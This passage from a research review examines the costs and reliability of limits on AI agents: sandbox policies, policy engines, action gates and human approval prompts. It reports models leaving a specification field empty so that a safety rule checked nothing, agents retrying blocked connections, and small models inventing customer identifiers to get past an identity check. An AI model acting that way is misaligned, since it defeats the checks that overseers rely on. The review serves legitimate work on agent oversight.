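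AI can also write the specification that a proof is about, which is harder to check than the proof. Moon and Varshney had Claude models write both. In one experiment, the models could read the harness's code while writing the specification, but their required template had no field for one of the agent's important effects. They left the closest matching field empty, so the safety rule about that field held for every run because there was nothing to check, and the effect went unmonitored. Dafny accepted the proof, and the specification passed all three of Moon and Varshney's tests for bad specifications.

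When the models wrote the safety rule without access to the code, they used the field to represent the effect, and the rule wasn't empty. Moon and Varshney also recommend checking that each rule applies to at least one event that can occur. That check would catch an empty rule but not the shield for dry roads, whose rule applies every time the car brakes.

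## How much useful work do enforced limits cost?

Limits confine an agent only while they are switched on, and people switch off the ones that get in their way. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. In 80 of them, actions ran automatically, in some cases because the user preferred the risk to answering hundreds of prompts per session. A limit's reliability in practice therefore depends partly on how many tasks it causes to fail and how much money and attention it takes.

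### Boundary-Bench: agents under ordinary company security

In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) measured how much useful work agents lose under controls that many companies already apply to staff and software. Their benchmark, Boundary-Bench, uses 89 command-line tasks from an existing test, such as compiling a program or setting up a web server. Twelve agents, each a model in a particular harness, tried every task three times at each of three policy levels.

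At the open level, the agent had administrator rights, unrestricted internet access and a writable file system. The middle level removed only the administrator rights. The strictest level also made files read-only outside a few working folders and limited network traffic to 205 domains that developers commonly use. The operating system enforced these limits and nobody told the agents about them, so an agent learned of a limit only when an action failed.

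All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more under the strictest level. The table includes the extremes on both measures.

| Model | Success, open level | Success, no administrator rights | Success, strictest level | Cost increase, open to strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 82.0% | 73.0% | 74.9% | 167% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.9% | 72.3% | 74.2% | 29% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 79.0% | 65.9% | 67.8% | 19% |
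| GPT-5.6 Luna | 71.9% | 56.6% | 53.9% | 16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.4% | 60.3% | 55.1% | 21% |

Grok 4.5's success rate fell the least, by 7.1 percentage points, but its cost rose the most. Claude Sonnet 5's success rate fell the most, by 18.3 points. With three trials per task, small differences between agents mean little.

The 12 agents' average success rate fell from 74% to 61% when they lost administrator rights, and to 59% under the strictest level. Most of the loss therefore came from removing administrator rights, a restriction that many companies would consider basic. The drop probably reflects the tasks as much as the agents, since many of the benchmark's own solutions install software for the whole machine.

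Seven tasks became impossible under the strictest level. Six required the agent to write to a protected part of the file system, and one needed a file from a site that wasn't on the list. Excluding these seven tasks, the agents lost between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

Faulty grading slightly exaggerated the losses. Five of the programs that score the tasks required incidental details that the policy blocked, such as finding a tool in a standard system folder. On one task, every agent scored zero, although most had built the database program SQLite in the folder that the task named. After Davidovich and colleagues corrected the grader, the success rate on that task rose to 81%. A second correction raised another task's success rate from 0% to 19%, and the other three made no difference. Together, the corrections changed 36 of 3,204 runs from failures to successes, which raised the overall success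 rate by about one percentage point.

A different grader was too lenient. It passed 13 runs in which agents gave the correct number of tokens in a dataset they couldn't download. The models may have memorised the answer.

### What blocked agents do

Blocked agents rarely gave up. On the 82 tasks that were still possible, the share of runs that stopped early barely changed, from 2.4% to 2.7%. The share that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share that finished with a wrong solution rose from 12.8% to 15.5%.

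To find out what caused the extra cost, Davidovich and colleagues ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times on each of two tasks, at both the open and the strictest level. The median cost roughly tripled on both tasks at the strictest level, while the success rate stayed at 84% on one and fell from 90% to 29% on the other. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as compiling a tool from source when the agent couldn't install it. Failed runs cost about as much as successful ones.

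At the strictest level, a third of the runs with complete records included at least one blocked action. Runs that met a network block averaged 10.5 refused connections, and one had 171. Davidovich and colleagues estimate that 62% of refused connections were repeat attempts to reach a destination after an earlier refusal.

Agents may have been testing the boundary, but the retries could also be routine. Package installers automatically retry failed downloads, and the records don't show which retries were deliberate. Agents never repeated an action after an error that looked final, such as a failed write to a read-only disk.

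An operator can predict much of the limits' effect without running an agent, by checking whether known solutions still work. On the 50 tasks whose reference solution still worked under the strictest level, agents' success rate fell only from 73.8% to 71.8%. On the 32 that needed a new solution, it fell from 70.3% to 54.5%, and the cost rose to about 2.6 times the original. A company could replay its usual procedures under a proposed policy and fix those that fail before any agent wastes time on them. Telling agents about the limits in advance might also help, but the study didn't test this or measure how much harm the limits would prevent.

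### Policy engines on open-ended tasks

Unlike Boundary-Bench, which restricts the machine, policy engines restrict individual tool calls. According to Davidovich and colleagues, the 2025 paper on CaMeL reported that task success fell by several percentage points and the agent used 2.8 times as many tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. Shi and colleagues reported that Progent largely preserved success on AgentDojo and ASB.

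AgentDojo is an easy test in one respect, because an agent can plan nearly all of the tasks from the user's request alone. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require a change of plan along the way, compared with all 60 in their own benchmark. For example, an agent might have to log in before it can buy something, using a one-time code it fetches from an email. Their tasks also take about twice as many steps on average, and the agent has more tools to choose from. The table shows the share of tasks completed when the agent was not under attack.

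| Model | No defence | Progent | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 7% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52% | 25% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 60% | 13% | 0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10% | 3% | 0% |

CaMeL fixes its program at the start, so it cannot add a step that becomes necessary later. Progent can update its policy, but when more tools were available, it often misidentified the ones the task needed. These mistakes accumulated over long runs until Progent was blocking almost every useful tool. No attack succeeded against CaMeL, but it also completed no tasks, which made it easy to protect.

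These figures are close to a worst case, because Li and colleagues chose the kind of task that strict planning handles badly. The four models are also old. Three of the researchers had designed a competing engine, DRIFT, which completed 30–37% of tasks with the three commercial models. Even so, the results are a good reason to doubt that an assistant with a broad job would lose as little useful work under Progent as agents did on AgentDojo.

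Choosing permissions automatically can also block useful work. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) compared classifiers that decide which permissions a task should have. One classifier removed at least one necessary permission from 21% of tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 11%, but left more residual risk.

### When a gate helps the agent finish

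Blocking an action can also raise task success. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) tested an agent that handles customer requests for a simulated airline. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed request, so the cancellation tool will cancel a booking even when the airline's rules forbid it. It reports no error, and the agent may tell the customer that nothing went wrong. Silent mistakes like this made up 78% of the failures of an agent based on GPT-4o mini.

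Reddy and colleagues added four gates, small programs that compare each proposed change with the booking records and the rules. The agent's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0% over 250 runs. A repetition with 750 new runs produced nearly the same gain, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26% of tasks in all five attempts, up from 8%.

Almost all the improvement came from the gate on cancellations, which blocked 161 calls, all correctly. The baggage gate was correct in only 2 of 42 cases. When the researchers removed gates one at a time from a larger set of five, success fell only when they removed the cancellation gate. A newer model, GPT-5.2, also improved with the four gates, from 61.2% to 71.6%. That result is less certain because it comes from a single set of runs and the plausible range for the gain starts at 0.4 points.

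A gate can raise success when the tool would otherwise carry out a forbidden action, the records show that the action is forbidden, and the action would make the task fail. For example, if Ray's assistant has to pay all outstanding invoices, a gate can stop it from paying one already marked as paid. The gate adds little if the tool already makes that check. In a simulated shop whose tools refuse improper requests, Reddy and colleagues found no clear benefit from adding a gate.

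The agent also has to find an acceptable alternative after the refusal. On one airline task, the same gate repeatedly blocked it, and it failed all five runs. Reddy and colleagues wrote and tested the gates on the same 50 tasks, so the gain could be smaller on new ones. They didn't test whether reminding the model of the rules would have worked equally well.

Sah, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *The Verifier Tax*, found much worse results on a related benchmark with two small open models. Enforcement stopped up to 94% of rule-breaking actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks without breaking a rule. They often invented customer identifiers to get past a required identity check. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, rates the certainty of this finding as very low because nobody has replicated it independently. The two studies don't necessarily conflict,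 because a gate can prevent mistakes in work the agent is otherwise able to do but can't give it abilities it lacks.

### What it costs to ask a person

Human approval takes attention, and how much depends on how often the agent asks. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) measured an average of 0.75 prompts per ordinary AgentDojo task for its own approval system, which seems bearable. Coding agents ask much more often. Anthropic describes developers facing dozens or hundreds of such decisions a day.

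Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but most requests are harmless, so this doesn't prove that users are careless. Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command is better evidence of carelessness. Testers refused the command about 17% of the time early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. They were working in a test environment rather than on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real developer would.

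*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approve at least one type of action without looking closely. 21% said they often did so for reading passwords and other sensitive files, and 36% for using the internet or outside services.

Among developers who carefully review most or all of the code an agent writes, 61% often approve some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to do this than those who didn't (70% against 43%), even after adjusting for how much they used agents. The sample wasn't representative and developers reported their own behavior, but people seem unlikely to exaggerate this habit.

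It is therefore risky to treat a history of approvals as evidence that an agent deserves more freedom. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which studied software practitioners, warns that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or deadlines instead of growing trust. Even careful approvals prove less than they seem to. Taneja and Weber consider a rule that stops asking after ten approvals without a problem. If an agent goes wrong 25.9% of the time, the chance of ten good actions in a row is

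(1 − 0.259)^10 ≈ 5%.

At the usual 95% confidence level, ten good actions therefore can't rule out an agent that fails a quarter of the time.

### Ways to ask less

One remedy is to let users grant permission for a whole session or write standing rules. But people seem to make these permissions too broad, based on Anthropic's data. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written rules that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow any program in a language such as Python to run, which in effect allows almost anything.

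Another is to approve everything that happens inside a sandbox. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that this is safe only if the sandbox is set up correctly, and the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic show how easily operators get that wrong.

People seem to stay more attentive when they approve a plan instead of each step. Claude Code's users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of individual requests. Some of the difference must be because a plan contains more to disagree with, and users may reject something for its quality rather than its safety. Approving a plan also doesn't help if the agent later departs from it.

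The most direct evidence is for replacing the person with a judge. Anthropic's judge blocked far more of the planted commands than the testers did. In real sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the judge. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and Anthropic was evaluating its own product.

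The most intuitive remedy is for agents to ask only about irreversible or otherwise serious actions. This fits the survey by Wu and colleagues, in which 65% of developers wanted the agent to check with them before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code. But none of these studies tested whether real users read prompts more carefully when they receive only the serious ones.

The closest evidence is a simulation in *Approve What, Exactly?*, which assumes that each prompt makes a person more likely to approve the next. When the system asked only about amounts and new payees, attacks succeeded in 31% of sessions, and 25 of those 31 percentage points came from actions it no longer asked about. The figures depend on the assumed rate of fatigue, but an operator who cuts prompts needs another limit, such as a daily cap, on the actions that no longer require approval.

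The remaining prompts could also be easier to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* links 31 of its reports to prompts that displayed a command without its effects. A request to run a setup script, for instance, looks routine whatever the script contains. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspect line-by-line comparisons of code changes were less likely to approve four of the riskiest types of action without close review. Those developers may just be more careful, but a prompt that showed which files a command would delete and whether they could be restored would at least give careful users something to check.
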